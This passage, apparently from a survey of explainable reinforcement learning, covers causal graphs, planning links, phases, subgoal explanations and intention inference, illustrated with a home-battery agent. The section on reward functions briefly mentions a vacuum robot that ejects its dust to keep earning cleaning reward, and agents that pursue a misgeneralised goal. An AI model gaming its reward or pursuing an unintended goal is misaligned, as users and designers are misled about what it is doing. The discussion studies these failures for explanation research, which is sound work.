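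For each pair of quantities, their program instead estimates how the second would change if the first were higher and everything else stayed the same. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of its estimates all lie on the same side of zero. With 14 quantities, the program took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on the older tests.

In the strategy game MicroRTS, one of the resulting graphs contains a chain that links the blue player's barracks to its long-range units, and those units to a reduction in the red player's heavy units. A few steps later, a long-range unit from the new barracks destroyed a heavy unit. That outcome fits the chain, but one case cannot show how often such chains are right.

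In a small study, eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen next. They were correct in all eight cases with the causal graphs and in four of eight with a display of influential features and earlier states. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. Although the participants had each played for more than seven years, one still needed help with a graph in which two types of unit reduced each other's numbers. This participant first read the graph as a contradiction, but it meant that a player has to choose which type to produce. A householder would probably need the explanation in a sentence instead of a graph.

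Both methods require people to choose the quantities. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of variables in StarCraft to six, and Zhang and colleagues used counts of units that experts had selected. The estimates also assume that these quantities include everything relevant. A program that recorded only the battery's charge and the bill could find that a full battery lowers the bill, but not that the evening price is the reason. Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs describe the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning.

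### Causal links in automated planning

Automated planning is a branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a description of what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). Because the program has this description from the start, it can derive which actions depend on which instead of guessing.

Planners record such a dependence as a causal link. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines it as a combination of an action, a fact that this action makes true, and a later action that needs the fact. For example, a robot moves to a location so that it can prepare an object there, and the fact that connects the two actions is the robot's presence at that location. For the battery, the link is:

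fill at hour 0 → the battery is full → use stored electricity at hour 4

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out in *Explainable Planning* that a program can answer "Why did you do that?" simply by naming the later action that the present one allows. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the battery, a program that manages an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network can meet the evening peak without exceeding its thermal limits. It acts early because demand is too high by the evening to reconfigure the network. An explanation that includes that reason also answers "Why now?"

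Causal links provide only one of several kinds of reason for an action. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues generate explanations from plans that also record the timing of actions and the larger task each action belongs to.

When we know a later action's preconditions, we can prove that it depends on an earlier action. For example, the house needs a charged battery to use stored electricity in the evening. The battery is empty at hour 0, and only the planned charging fills it before hour 4, so the evening use would be impossible without that charging. This proof fails for the house with solar panels because the panels also charge the battery.

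An action can help make a later benefit possible and still be unnecessary. Suppose the battery is already full at hour 0, and a plan empties it and fills it again. Emptying it makes room for filling, and filling makes the evening use possible. If the plan skipped both steps, the battery would still be full. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how a program can search for a plan in which an action suggested by the user is not redundant in this way. The program forbids one of the redundant actions, makes a new plan and checks again, which can take a long time.

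Even a complete proof applies only to the description the planner uses. It shows that the house can use the stored electricity if the battery works as described, but it doesn't show that the evening price will be high. The first link in the battery's opportunity chain follows from how a battery works, but the second needs a forecast with a probability.

This division is useful for reinforcement learning too. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that enabled actions are difficult to find when an agent has no model of its environment. But the agent's builders often have one, in the rules of the simulator or the specifications of the equipment. They can write down the preconditions they know and use statistical methods for the rest. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues see no reason in principle why explanation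 methods from planning should not apply to reinforcement learning, though they find that the separation between the fields has hindered such exchanges.

A proven chain from an action to a later benefit explains the choice only if that benefit influenced the agent. Filling the battery would also make the evening use possible for the agent with γ at 0.80, yet that agent waits every day.

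## Grouping many steps into phases

The battery's opportunity chain has only two links, so one sentence can explain it. Many agents make far more decisions before a benefit arrives. If the battery agent chose an action every minute, it would make 240 choices before hour 4, and listing them all would make it hard to see why the agent filled the battery.

Temporal abstraction shortens such a list by describing many steps as one longer unit, such as a phase or a skill. The battery's five hourly actions then become three phases: fill, hold and use. With these phases, the householder can see why nothing happens for three hours after the agent spent her £1.00.

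### Options

The usual formal version of a phase is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in 1999. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give its three parts: the states in which it may start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the probability that it ends in a given state or at a given time. The battery's phases fit this definition:

| Option | May start | Policy while it runs | Ends |
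|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | At hour 0, if the battery is not full | Charge | When the battery is full |
| Hold | When the battery is full, before hour 4 | Wait | At hour 4 |
| Use | At hour 4, if the battery is full | Wait, while the house draws on the battery | When the house has had its 5 kWh |

The hold and use phases consist of the same action, because the agent can only wait after hour 0. An event in the house separates them. A program that grouped steps only by repeated actions would merge the two phases and leave out the evening use, which is the reason for filling the battery.

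An option has a Q-value, just as a single action does. For an agent that always picks the best next option, it is:

Q(s, o) = E[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

Here o is the option, R is the discounted reward collected while it runs, k is the number of steps it lasts, and s′ is the state in which it ends. If the agent treats waiting from hour 0 to hour 4 as one option, then k = 4, and with γ = 0.99 the option's Q-value is −1.68, the same as for waiting as a single action.

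Grouping leaves the comparison with filling unchanged only if the discount is still applied per hour, not per phase. The agent with γ = 0.80 waits every day because it values the evening bill at −0.72, and filling costs 1.00. An explainer who counted the four-hour wait as one step would value the bill at −1.40 and wrongly conclude that this agent prefers to fill.

### Phases that the agent uses to decide

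Designers can build options into an agent with a two-level policy. If the upper level compares the options' Q-values, the explainer can describe the phase as something the agent chose and contrast it with another option, such as waiting until the evening.

A designer may call an option "save for the evening", but the lower-level policy learns from rewards and may do something else, so the explainer should compare the name with recorded behaviour. Some agents can also interrupt an option before its normal end, which makes a statement like "it will hold the charge until hour 4" too strong.

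A flat agent chooses one step at a time and has no options. People can still describe its behaviour in phases afterwards, and these phases may be useful to the householder even though the agent never chose among them.

### Finding phases in a flat agent

Zahavy and colleagues developed a method that finds phases in recorded behaviour. It produces a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is a skill that leads from one group to another. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, describe the same model. For Atari games, the method works as follows:

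1. Let the trained agent play, and record the activity in the last hidden layer of its neural network, along with its estimate of the value of each state. The researchers recorded 120,000 states per game, with 512 numbers for each.
2. Compress these numbers into two coordinates, so that states with similar network activity lie close together on a map. Add the value estimate as a third coordinate.
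3. Sort the states into clusters. The standard method, K-means, puts each state in the cluster with the nearest centre. The modified version also considers the states up to w steps before and after it, which makes neighbouring steps more likely to share a cluster.
4. Treat each move from one cluster to another as a skill. Calculate its average length and reward, and count how often each cluster leads to each of the others.
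5. Repeat this with 15 to 25 clusters and with w from 1 to 7. Keep the model that ranks well on four criteria together: agreement with the agent's value estimates, compact clusters, long stays in each cluster and few different exits from it.

The criteria conflict. Baram and colleagues found that a small w gives compact clusters but complicated transitions between them, while a large w gives longer stays in looser clusters. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better than the chosen model on any criterion. This rules out a meaningless grouping but doesn't show that the phases are the best ones for a user.

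Both papers give the value of the clusters as (I + γᵏP)⁻¹r, where P contains the transition probabilities and r the rewards, but the plus should be a minus. With the plus, a house that keeps its battery empty from hour 1 and pays £1.75 at hour 4 would appear to gain 1.70.

In Breakout, Zahavy and colleagues first examined the map by hand and found three clusters that the agent does not leave until it has dug a tunnel on the left side of the wall. It then moves to clusters where the ball is above or below the bricks. The automatic method recovered most of this division.

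This is better evidence about tunnels than the saliency maps because it follows the agent's behaviour over time. The agent's value estimates also rise as the tunnel nears completion, which suggests that they reflect the points to come. But the recorded games contain only the normal wall. In experiments by Atrey and colleagues, highlights failed to follow a moved tunnel, which is a reason to limit the claim to tunnels in their usual place.

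Baram and colleagues also used the graph to stop games that were going badly. They ended a game when its sequence of phases resembled low-scoring games more than high-scoring ones, and averaged the scores of the games that remained:

| Game | Average of all games | Average of games not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
| Pac-Man | 230 | 241 |

They call this an improvement in performance, but removing weak games raises the average without making the agent play better. The result still suggests that the order of phases carries information about how a game will end, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. An explainer could use this information to warn a user that the agent has departed from its usual order of phases.

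The method assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The battery's environment is not deterministic. If an arrow in the battery's graph had a probability of 0.2, the householder could not tell whether the agent sometimes chooses that phase or electricity is sometimes cheap in the evening.

Topin and Veloso's abstracted policy graphs, from 2019, draw the boundaries differently, by grouping states that the policy treats alike. Arrows between the groups show the probability of moving from one to another. For the battery, "empty at hour 0" would lead to "full and waiting" with a probability of 1. In his review of the field, Towers lists a gridworld as the test for this method and records no user study.

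Sreedharan and colleagues' *TLdR* (2020) summarises a policy by its landmarks, which are conditions that every successful run has to meet at some point. For the taxi that was short of fuel, having the passenger on board is a landmark, because no delivery can happen without it. Refuelling is a landmark when the taxi has 9 units of fuel but not when it has 10.

Landmarks make natural boundaries because they mark progress the user can check. However, the explainer has to decide which runs to compare. Every run of the battery agent includes a full battery, but the house could also get through the evening on grid electricity. A full battery is therefore a landmark of this agent's behaviour, not of the task.

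### What users gain from grouping

Grouping should help most when an agent acts many times a second. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested grouping with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. Their explanations link each action to a concept that matters for the landing, such as firing the left engine to reduce tilt. Temporal grouping uses one sentence to describe a repeated pattern, such as alternating the two side engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Information filtering removes concepts that are not urgent at the moment.

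The study had 105 participants in seven groups. They played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent play with the explanations assigned to their group, and then played three more. The researchers measured how much each person's score per action improved. People who saw explanations with both grouping and filtering improved significantly more than people who saw no explanation, only the agent's actions, the values of the actions, or the full list of concepts at every step.

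Das and colleagues conclude that grouping and filtering are both crucial. Their data don't firmly support this, because the paper reports no significant advantage of using both over using either alone. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from adding either one. A second experiment, in which 75 people played Connect 4, fits the idea that grouping matters when actions come quickly. Players make one move at a time in that game, and explanations without grouping improved their scores.

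None of this tests explanations based on later benefits. Das and colleagues exclude actions that matter only because of a later step, such as a pawn move that prepares a capture two moves ahead. Their filter also keeps only concepts that affect the goal immediately, so for the battery at hour 0, it would remove the evening bill.

*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) studies text adventures, where the benefit of an action can come much later. In *Zork*, for example, the player has to pick up a lamp early on. This brings no reward, but much later the player needs the lamp to get through a dark place. The agent, HEX-RL, can explain each step as it plays, and afterwards a program reduces the whole game to its most important steps.

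The program selects these steps with three filters. The first works backwards from the end of the game and uses hundreds of recorded games to estimate which earlier steps each later step depends on. For example, "take egg" always comes before "open egg". The second uses a language model trained on human games to keep steps whose actions a person would be likely to take. The third keeps steps that share an object or a place with the action being explained, or that have a reward or a strongly positive or negative value estimate.

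Participants rated the step-by-step and condensed explanations from 1 to 5. The condensed ones scored significantly higher on whether people could understand the sequence of actions in view of the goal, which matters when an action's benefit comes later. Scores for confidence, human-likeness, understandability and readability were comparable. These ratings don't test how well participants actually understood the actions.

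The first filter relies on the order of actions, which, as in the distal explanation model, does not prove that one action needs another. The language model may also remove a step that people would rarely take, although unusual steps most need explaining. Peng and colleagues found that the explanations failed mainly when many paths led to the same result, because the first filter then missed important steps.

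A user also needs to tell a sound action from a mistake, and one study comes close to measuring this. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, asked people to imagine being trapped in an office building after an earthquake while a robot guided them out and explained how the building had changed. In the hierarchical version, the robot first gave a general cause, such as a power cut. It added details, such as a locked door or a lift that wasn't working, only if the person still found its plan surprising.

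The researchers inserted three random actions among 36 and asked participants which actions seemed questionable. They compared the hierarchical version with two earlier methods, one that spreads the explanations over the course of the plan and one that puts them in a helpful order. The results come from 54 usable responses over ten scenarios:

| Explanations | Reported accuracy | Average number of explanations | Actions that participants questioned |
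|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 94.4% | 4.3 | 3.17 |
| Spread over the plan | 86.6% | 9.3 | 4.71 |
| In a helpful order | 77.5% | 9.0 | 7.16 |

People who received hierarchical explanations questioned about as many actions as the researchers had planted, with about half as many explanations. The table doesn't show whether the questioned actions were the planted ones, so the match is encouraging but incomplete evidence. The study also grouped facts by common cause rather than steps by time. It used reinforcement learning to choose which explanations to give, but a planner produced the robot's route. The results support giving the general reason before the details, but they don't show whether grouping steps into phases helps people understand a reinforcement-learning agent.

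### Boundaries that the agent does not respect

A grouping can easily go wrong, as Zahavy and colleagues show using an agent that walks through a grid to a ball and back. They had trained the agent to use skills, so they could compare the clusters with the real phases. When they grouped states by position, the clusters mixed the outward and return trips because the two routes overlap. The clusters matched the skills only after the researchers mirrored the positions on the return trip, which separated the routes.

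A battery that charges and discharges gradually would cause the same problem. It is half full once while charging and once while discharging, and a program that grouped steps by charge level alone would put both moments in the same phase. The grouping also has to account for whether the charge is rising or falling.

Towers tested phases from the clustering method on an agent that plays Breakout. If a phase is real, two examples of it should contain similar sequences of actions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, examples of the same phase resembled each other less (0.60) than they resembled examples of another phase (0.64). Some of these phases lasted a single action and others several hundred. When Towers labelled phases by hand, examples of the same phase resembled each other more (0.49 to 0.56) than they resembled examples of other phases (0.33 to 0.41).

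That comparison favours the hand-made labels (staying still, moving left and moving right) because examples of a label like "moving left" share their actions almost by definition. A good phase can contain different actions on different days, and the battery's hold and use phases differ even though their actions are the same. A low score is therefore a reason to inspect a phase, but it doesn't prove that the phase is wrong.

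Users may not notice a poor grouping. Towers showed 26 students short videos of the agent's past behavior and asked them to rate these as explanations from 1 to 5. Clips of phases from the clustering method averaged 3.3, well above saliency maps at 2.5, even though the phases lacked coherence. Fixed-length clips from similar past situations did slightly better at 3.5. Phase clips with a written description of the phase reached 4.0. The descriptions seem to have helped more than the division into phases.

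Even a sensible phase can suggest a commitment that a flat agent has not made. Suppose the battery agent could also sell its charge at hour 2. Keeping the 5 kWh saves an average of £1.75 two hours later, which is worth £1.72 to the agent at hour 2, so it would sell if the grid offered more than about 34p per kWh. A householder told that the agent was holding the charge for the evening would then find the battery empty.

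### Steps that disappear inside a phase

Grouping steps into a phase can hide the step that matters most. In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, but it loses a life if it surfaces without having picked up a diver. The summary "It shoots enemies and then surfaces for air" covers most of what a viewer sees but omits the diver, who takes up only a few pixels on the screen. Someone relying on that summary could not explain why the agent sometimes stays just below the surface while its oxygen runs low. An explainer can look for such steps by removing or changing one step in a simulator and checking whether the next phase still succeeds.

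Long phases also don't help much in predicting the next action. Zahavy and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent collects the four bonus items in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left and then crossing to the top right. A user who knows this can predict where the agent is going but not which way it will turn at the next junction. If she needs to predict single moves, the explanation has to include the pattern within the phase, as the sentence about alternating engines does.

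Simplifying the graph can also remove outcomes. Zahavy and colleagues drop transitions with a probability below 0.1 to keep the graph readable. If each of ten phases had an 8% chance of ending in failure, the graph would show no failures, although 57% of runs would include at least one. Rare transitions that lead to a serious loss should stay in the graph.

### How long a phase should be

A delayed rationale needs a phase that ends before the benefit arrives. If the explainer merged fill, hold and use into one phase called "cover the evening", the delay would no longer be visible, as happened with an agent that made only one decision a day.

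The user's question determines where the other boundaries go. Answering "Why did it not wait?" requires a boundary at hour 0, where the choice was between filling and waiting. Answering "Why did it not sell at hour 2?" requires one in the middle of the hold phase. A boundary is also useful wherever the user can still change the result. Neighbouring steps can stay together if they serve the same purpose and she has no decision to make between them, as with the three hours of holding.

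The 15 to 25 clusters used for Atari games are a poor guide for end users. The researchers chose that range because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They were studying whole games, whereas a householder with one question needs far fewer phases. She can start with fill, hold and use, then open a phase for details, much as the robot in the damaged building gave the general cause first.

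If the length of a phase varies, the explanation should give a range. For example, a phase that lasts 1 step half the time and 199 steps the other half never lasts its average of 100 steps. Using that average also distorts the Q-value. With γ at 0.99, a reward at the end of the phase keeps 56% of its value on average, but a calculation based on 100 steps gives 37%.

With a simulator, the explainer can check the phases before showing them. She could run 100 rollouts from the current state and count how many pass through the phases in the stated order. If only 70 do, she should say that the agent usually follows this order and describe what happens in the other 30.

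## Explaining an action by the goal it serves

The phases "fill", "hold" and "use" show the householder what the agent does and in what order. A goal-level explanation gives the goal or subgoal that an action serves, for example "The battery is filling to keep the evening bill low." She can follow it without knowing about reinforcement learning. But people can think of a goal for almost any action, including a mistaken one, so the explainer has to check that the action helps reach the goal and that the goal influenced the agent's choice.

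### How people explain what somebody did

A "why" question can be about a cause or a purpose. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds on Malle's research on how people explain behaviour. According to the paper, about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour are reasons, which cover what the person intended, how the action would help and often what the person believed about the situation. People also mention the history behind the reasons, and enabling factors, which explain how the action could succeed.

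| Part of the explanation | For the battery |
|---|---|
| Reason: the goal | To keep the electricity bill low |
| Reason: the belief | Evening electricity usually costs more, and a full battery can supply the house |
| History behind the reason | The designer trained the agent to reduce cost |
| Enabling factor | The battery was empty, and the agent could charge it at hour 0 |

The householder can check only the belief. After the tariff changed, filling was a mistake, but "to keep the bill low" would have sounded as convincing as before. A householder who had also been told the belief could have pointed out that evening electricity was now cheap.

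Dazeley and colleagues call an explanation that cites the agent's current goal "first-order", one level above a zero-order explanation, which only connects input and output. They also separate goals from objectives. A robot's goal may be to tidy a room, while its objectives are to do so efficiently and without damaging anything delicate. The goal alone won't explain why the robot takes a longer route around a vase.

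The householder already knows that the agent is meant to lower her bill. If she asks why it is charging now, she needs to know the precondition that charging meets. The house can use stored electricity at hour 4 only if the battery is full, and the agent can fill it only at hour 0. A guest who has never seen a home battery would learn more from being told that the agent is trying to lower the bill.

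### Checking that the action helps

To check that an action serves a goal, we can compare the probability of reaching the goal after the action and after the foil, with the agent following its own policy from then on:

gain = P(goal after action) − P(goal after foil)

Rollouts can supply both probabilities. The explainer can also learn them from experience with an update like the one for Q-values:

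P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α(g + (1 − g)P(s′, a′) − P(s, a))

Here g is 1 if the step reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the policy takes next. The factor 1 − g stops the count once the agent reaches the goal, so the result is the probability of reaching it at least once. As with other event predictions, there is no discount factor. Non-experts in the study by Cruz and colleagues preferred this kind of number to Q-values.

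The result depends heavily on how one defines the goal. For the battery, four definitions all sound like "keeping the bill low":

| Goal | After filling | After waiting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay less than £1.00 at hour 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Pay no more than £1.00 in total | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Pay the lower of the two possible totals | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Pay less than £1.00 in total | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

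The second and fourth goals differ by a penny but lead to opposite answers, because filling costs exactly £1.00. A worse problem is that the first goal ignores the cost of charging. If filling the battery cost £3.00, the probabilities in that row would stay the same, but the household would lose £1.25 a day on average. A goal in an explanation should therefore include the cost of the action, and the explanation should state the amounts of money at stake alongside the probability.

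These figures describe the house more than the agent, so a positive gain doesn't show why the agent chose the action. The figures are the same for the agent with γ = 0.80, even though that agent waits every day.

### Subgoals in a restaurant kitchen

In a long task, the final goal can't distinguish one step from another, since every step is supposed to serve it. A subgoal is more informative. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested this with a computer game before their work on Lunar Lander. Players cooked several meals with different delivery times, and a program recommended the next step in one of three forms:

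| Type of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| Action only | Chop the tomato. |
| Causal links | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad. |

A list of causal links can be correct and still leave a player unsure which meal to work on.

The 105 participants formed seven groups of 15. Three groups each received one type of advice from a program that always recommended the best step, and three each received one type from a program that was wrong about 15% of the time. The last group received no advice. After practising, everyone in the six advised groups played two games with advice and a final one without it.

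Players followed good recommendations about equally often with all three types of advice. Those who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad recommendations, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games (p < 0.05 against each of the other types). Das and colleagues nevertheless state this as a general result.

When the advice was error-free, players who saw subgoals delivered their meals with significantly less delay than players who got no advice. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the subgoals, because the second group got no recommendations either. In the final game, which is more informative, both groups that had seen subgoals were significantly faster than the group that had received only recommendations from the unreliable program (p < 0.05), so they seem to have learned more about the task. Das and colleagues also claim that the subgoal groups learned more than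 players who had seen causal links, but they report no significant difference in the final game to support this. In a separate test, 20 people watched 25 clips and preferred subgoals to both alternatives.

The study probably used a kind of error that was easy to spot with these explanations. The researchers produced bad advice by replacing a step for one meal with a step for a later one. If the explanation named the later meal, a player who knew the delivery times could see that the step came too early. Other mistakes would not show up this way. An agent that fills the battery because of an outdated tariff still has the right subgoal, so naming it would not help the householder notice the mistake.

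The program was also a planner, and its designers had given it the list of meals as subgoals. The study therefore shows how people use subgoals that are known to be correct, but someone explaining a reinforcement-learning agent often has to find the subgoals first.

### Goals that the agent receives as input

Designers can avoid that search by giving the agent explicit goals. In a two-level policy, the upper level can pick a goal and pass it to the lower level as an extra input, so the lower level learns to act differently for different goals. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which aim to make the policy interpretable. One combines the hierarchy with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value by kind of reward, to explain both the policy and individual actions.

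The combination is useful because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Suppose the household also wants protection against power cuts, and the agent can refuse to release its charge at hour 4. The upper level chooses between covering the evening and keeping a reserve. The advantages of filling over waiting might then be:

| Goal | Charging cost | Evening bill | Power-cut protection | Total |
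|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the evening | −1.00 | +1.68 | 0 | +0.68 |
| Keep a reserve | −1.00 | 0 | +1.20 | +0.20 |

The agent fills the battery in both cases. Under the second goal, though, the householder still pays for her evening electricity.

A flat agent that used the charge for each purpose half the time would have a single set of values, +0.84 for the evening bill and +0.60 for protection. She could not tell from these what would happen tonight, because they would fit both an agent that is about to cover most of her bill and one that will cover all of it on some evenings and none on others. Seeing the goal next to the figures lets her interpret them.

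This only moves part of the question up a level, because she may still ask why the agent's goal today is to keep a reserve. The explainer then has to compare the upper level's values for the two goals, and those values also need explaining. Someone also has to choose the set of goals before training. If that set contains only "cover the evening" and "keep a reserve", battery wear will never appear as a goal in an explanation, however much it affects the agent's choices.

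### Inferring intentions from recorded behaviour

Sometimes the explainer can't look inside the agent or change how it was trained. For these cases, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues summarise records of what the agent did in a policy graph. Each node is a simplified state, such as "holding soup, pot empty", and each arrow shows how often an action led from one state to another.

A person then proposes a desire, which consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, the desire to serve means standing in front of the counter with soup in hand and handing it over. The program calculates the agent's intention to fulfil the desire from its current state s:

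I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(fulfilling action at the end of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. It gives the probability that the agent will fulfil it, estimated from the agent's recorded behaviour. If this probability exceeds a chosen commitment threshold, the program attributes the intention to the agent.

A low threshold explains more of an agent's behaviour but produces more claims that turn out to be false. At one point in Overcooked, for example, an agent has an intention of 0.82 to serve soup. With a threshold of 0.5, the program reports that the agent intends to serve, but with 0.9 it gives no reason for what the agent is doing.

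The program can then answer three kinds of question. For "What do you intend to do?" it lists the intentions above the threshold. For "How?" it follows the states in which the intention is highest. In the soup example, the agent picks up the soup, moves right, moves down and hands it over. For "Why this action?" it calculates how much the action is expected to raise the intention:

increase = E[I(s′)] − I(s)

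This last calculation has a weakness that matters for delayed rationales. The intention in a state is an average over what the agent usually does there, so if the agent always takes the same action, the intention is the same before and after it, and the increase is zero. For example, suppose the desire is to run the house on stored electricity at hour 4. A battery agent that always fills at hour 0 has an intention of 1 both before and after filling, so filling appears to contribute nothing. If the agent waits by mistake 5% of the time, filling raises the intention from 0.95 to 1, an increase of 0.05. Filling is indispensable in both cases, but the increase measures how often the agent does something else.

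The soup example shows the same effect. Picking up the soup is necessary for delivering it, yet the reported increase is 0.01, presumably because the agent nearly always picks it up at that point. A comparison with the foil would be more informative. For example, the probability of using stored electricity is 1 after filling and 0 after waiting. Like other predictions learned from records, the graph's comparison is unreliable if the agent has rarely or never taken the alternative action, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge.

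The same comparison guards against attributing an intention to the agent when its environment alone determines the outcome. The battery agent will certainly be idle at hour 3, because it can do nothing else. A program given "being idle at hour 3" as a desire would calculate an intention of 1, even though idling is not the purpose of filling the battery.

An observer should not assume that an agent pursues the task's goal. In the game Overcooked, the goal is to deliver soup. In a kitchen that separates the two players, one trained agent often did the steps that lead to a cooked soup but never served one. Dividing the work is useful in that layout, so the agent may have been doing its share. Even so, the explanation "It is adding an onion in order to deliver soup" would wrongly imply that this agent goes on to deliver the soup itself.

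### The reward function is not the goal

The designer's reward function does not establish what goal a trained agent pursues. Pignatelli and colleagues do define goals in terms of reward, adopting the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This definition is convenient for a designer who has to turn a task into numbers.

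The reward function shapes the agent during training. Once learning has stopped, the battery agent acts by comparing its stored estimates, so changing the reward function would not change what it does tomorrow. The agents with γ at 0.99 and 0.80 had the same reward function, but only one fills the battery. An agent may also have failed to learn what the designer rewarded.

Rewards can also differ from what the designer wanted. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. This behaviour fits its reward, but explaining it as "cleaning the floor" would be misleading.

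Inferring a reward from behaviour is also unreliable when the record is short. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that any recorded history is the best possible under a reward function that gives 1 for reaching that history's final state and 0 for everything else. Some goal therefore always fits a single run. For example, the goal of having a full battery at hour 4 perfectly fits a day when the agent wastes £1.00. A proposed goal is informative only if it rules out something the agent might have done.

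### A plausible goal can be the wrong one

Even a long record may not show which of two goals an agent is pursuing if both have always required the same actions. The agent may then have learned the goal its designer did not intend, and nobody will notice until conditions change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently but pursues the unintended goal. Unlike the vacuum cleaner's problem, this can happen when the reward function is correct.

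Suppose the battery agent also receives a forecast of the evening's price and temperature. During its training winter, cold evenings were always expensive and mild ones always cheap. An agent that aims at a low bill and an agent that aims at a full battery for cold evenings would have behaved identically on every training day and earned the same reward. They differ only on days that the winter did not contain:

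| Forecast for the evening | Aims at a low bill | Aims at a full battery on cold evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, expensive | Fill | Fill |
| Mild, cheap | Wait | Wait |
| Cold, cheap | Wait | Fill |
| Mild, expensive | Fill | Wait |

Even a thousand days of the first two kinds would not help the explainer choose between the goals, but one day of the third or fourth kind would, provided the agent isn't exploring at that moment. She doesn't have to wait for such a day, because she can change the forecast in a simulator and see what the agent does.

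Until then, the explanation "It is filling the battery to keep the bill low" may describe the result correctly but be wrong about the agent's goal. Filling the battery does keep the bill low on a cold evening when electricity is expensive. But a householder who relies on the explanation will expect the agent to wait when electricity is cheap, and she will lose money on the first cold evening when it is.

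The claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels also fit every screen people had looked at, until Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel. Their experiment does not show what other goal, if any, the agent had.

### A Sokoban agent that makes plans

An agent trained without a model of its environment may not represent a goal. The tabular battery agent doesn't, because it stores only one number for each pair of state and action. A large neural network can represent more, and researchers have found plans in at least one.

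*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. The agent has no explicit model of the game, but its network does three rounds of computation before each move and keeps a separate set of numbers in memory for each square.

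The researchers had already seen signs of planning in the agent's behaviour. Such agents solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few steps first, as though they were using the time to plan. Bush and colleagues note that learned rules of thumb could also produce this behaviour, so they looked inside the network.

They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. The probes predicted far better from the agent's memory than from the picture of the board. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and could hardly have computed the solutions itself, so the information was probably already in the memory.

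Together, the predictions for all squares look like a route map, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. The map changes as the agent computes. In one example, the agent first marks a short route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the short route is impossible. In another, it reassigns a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions of its later moves became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

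A network can contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on its plan by changing the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and they added the pattern for the first step of the long route to the memory of one square. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

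| Layer changed | Agent's own route: learned pattern | Agent's own route: random pattern | Box's route: learned pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of patterns and covers 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 designs. The effect on the agent's own route is strong in every layer, while the effect on boxes is clear in the last layer and weaker in the first. Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's own route, so their averages are only a rough baseline.

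Because the plan influences what the agent does, an explainer can cite it as a reason. A person watching the agent push a box away from the nearest target would suspect a mistake, but the decoded plan could show that the agent is taking the box to another target by a longer route. The decoded plans contain errors, such as a missing arrow, so the explainer should compare them with what the agent goes on to do.

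The evidence about the agent's final goal is narrower. The researchers changed the route, and the agent still solved the puzzle, but they did not locate or change anything that represents "all boxes on targets". They measured how the plans influenced behaviour, but their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan.

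### What one can tell the user

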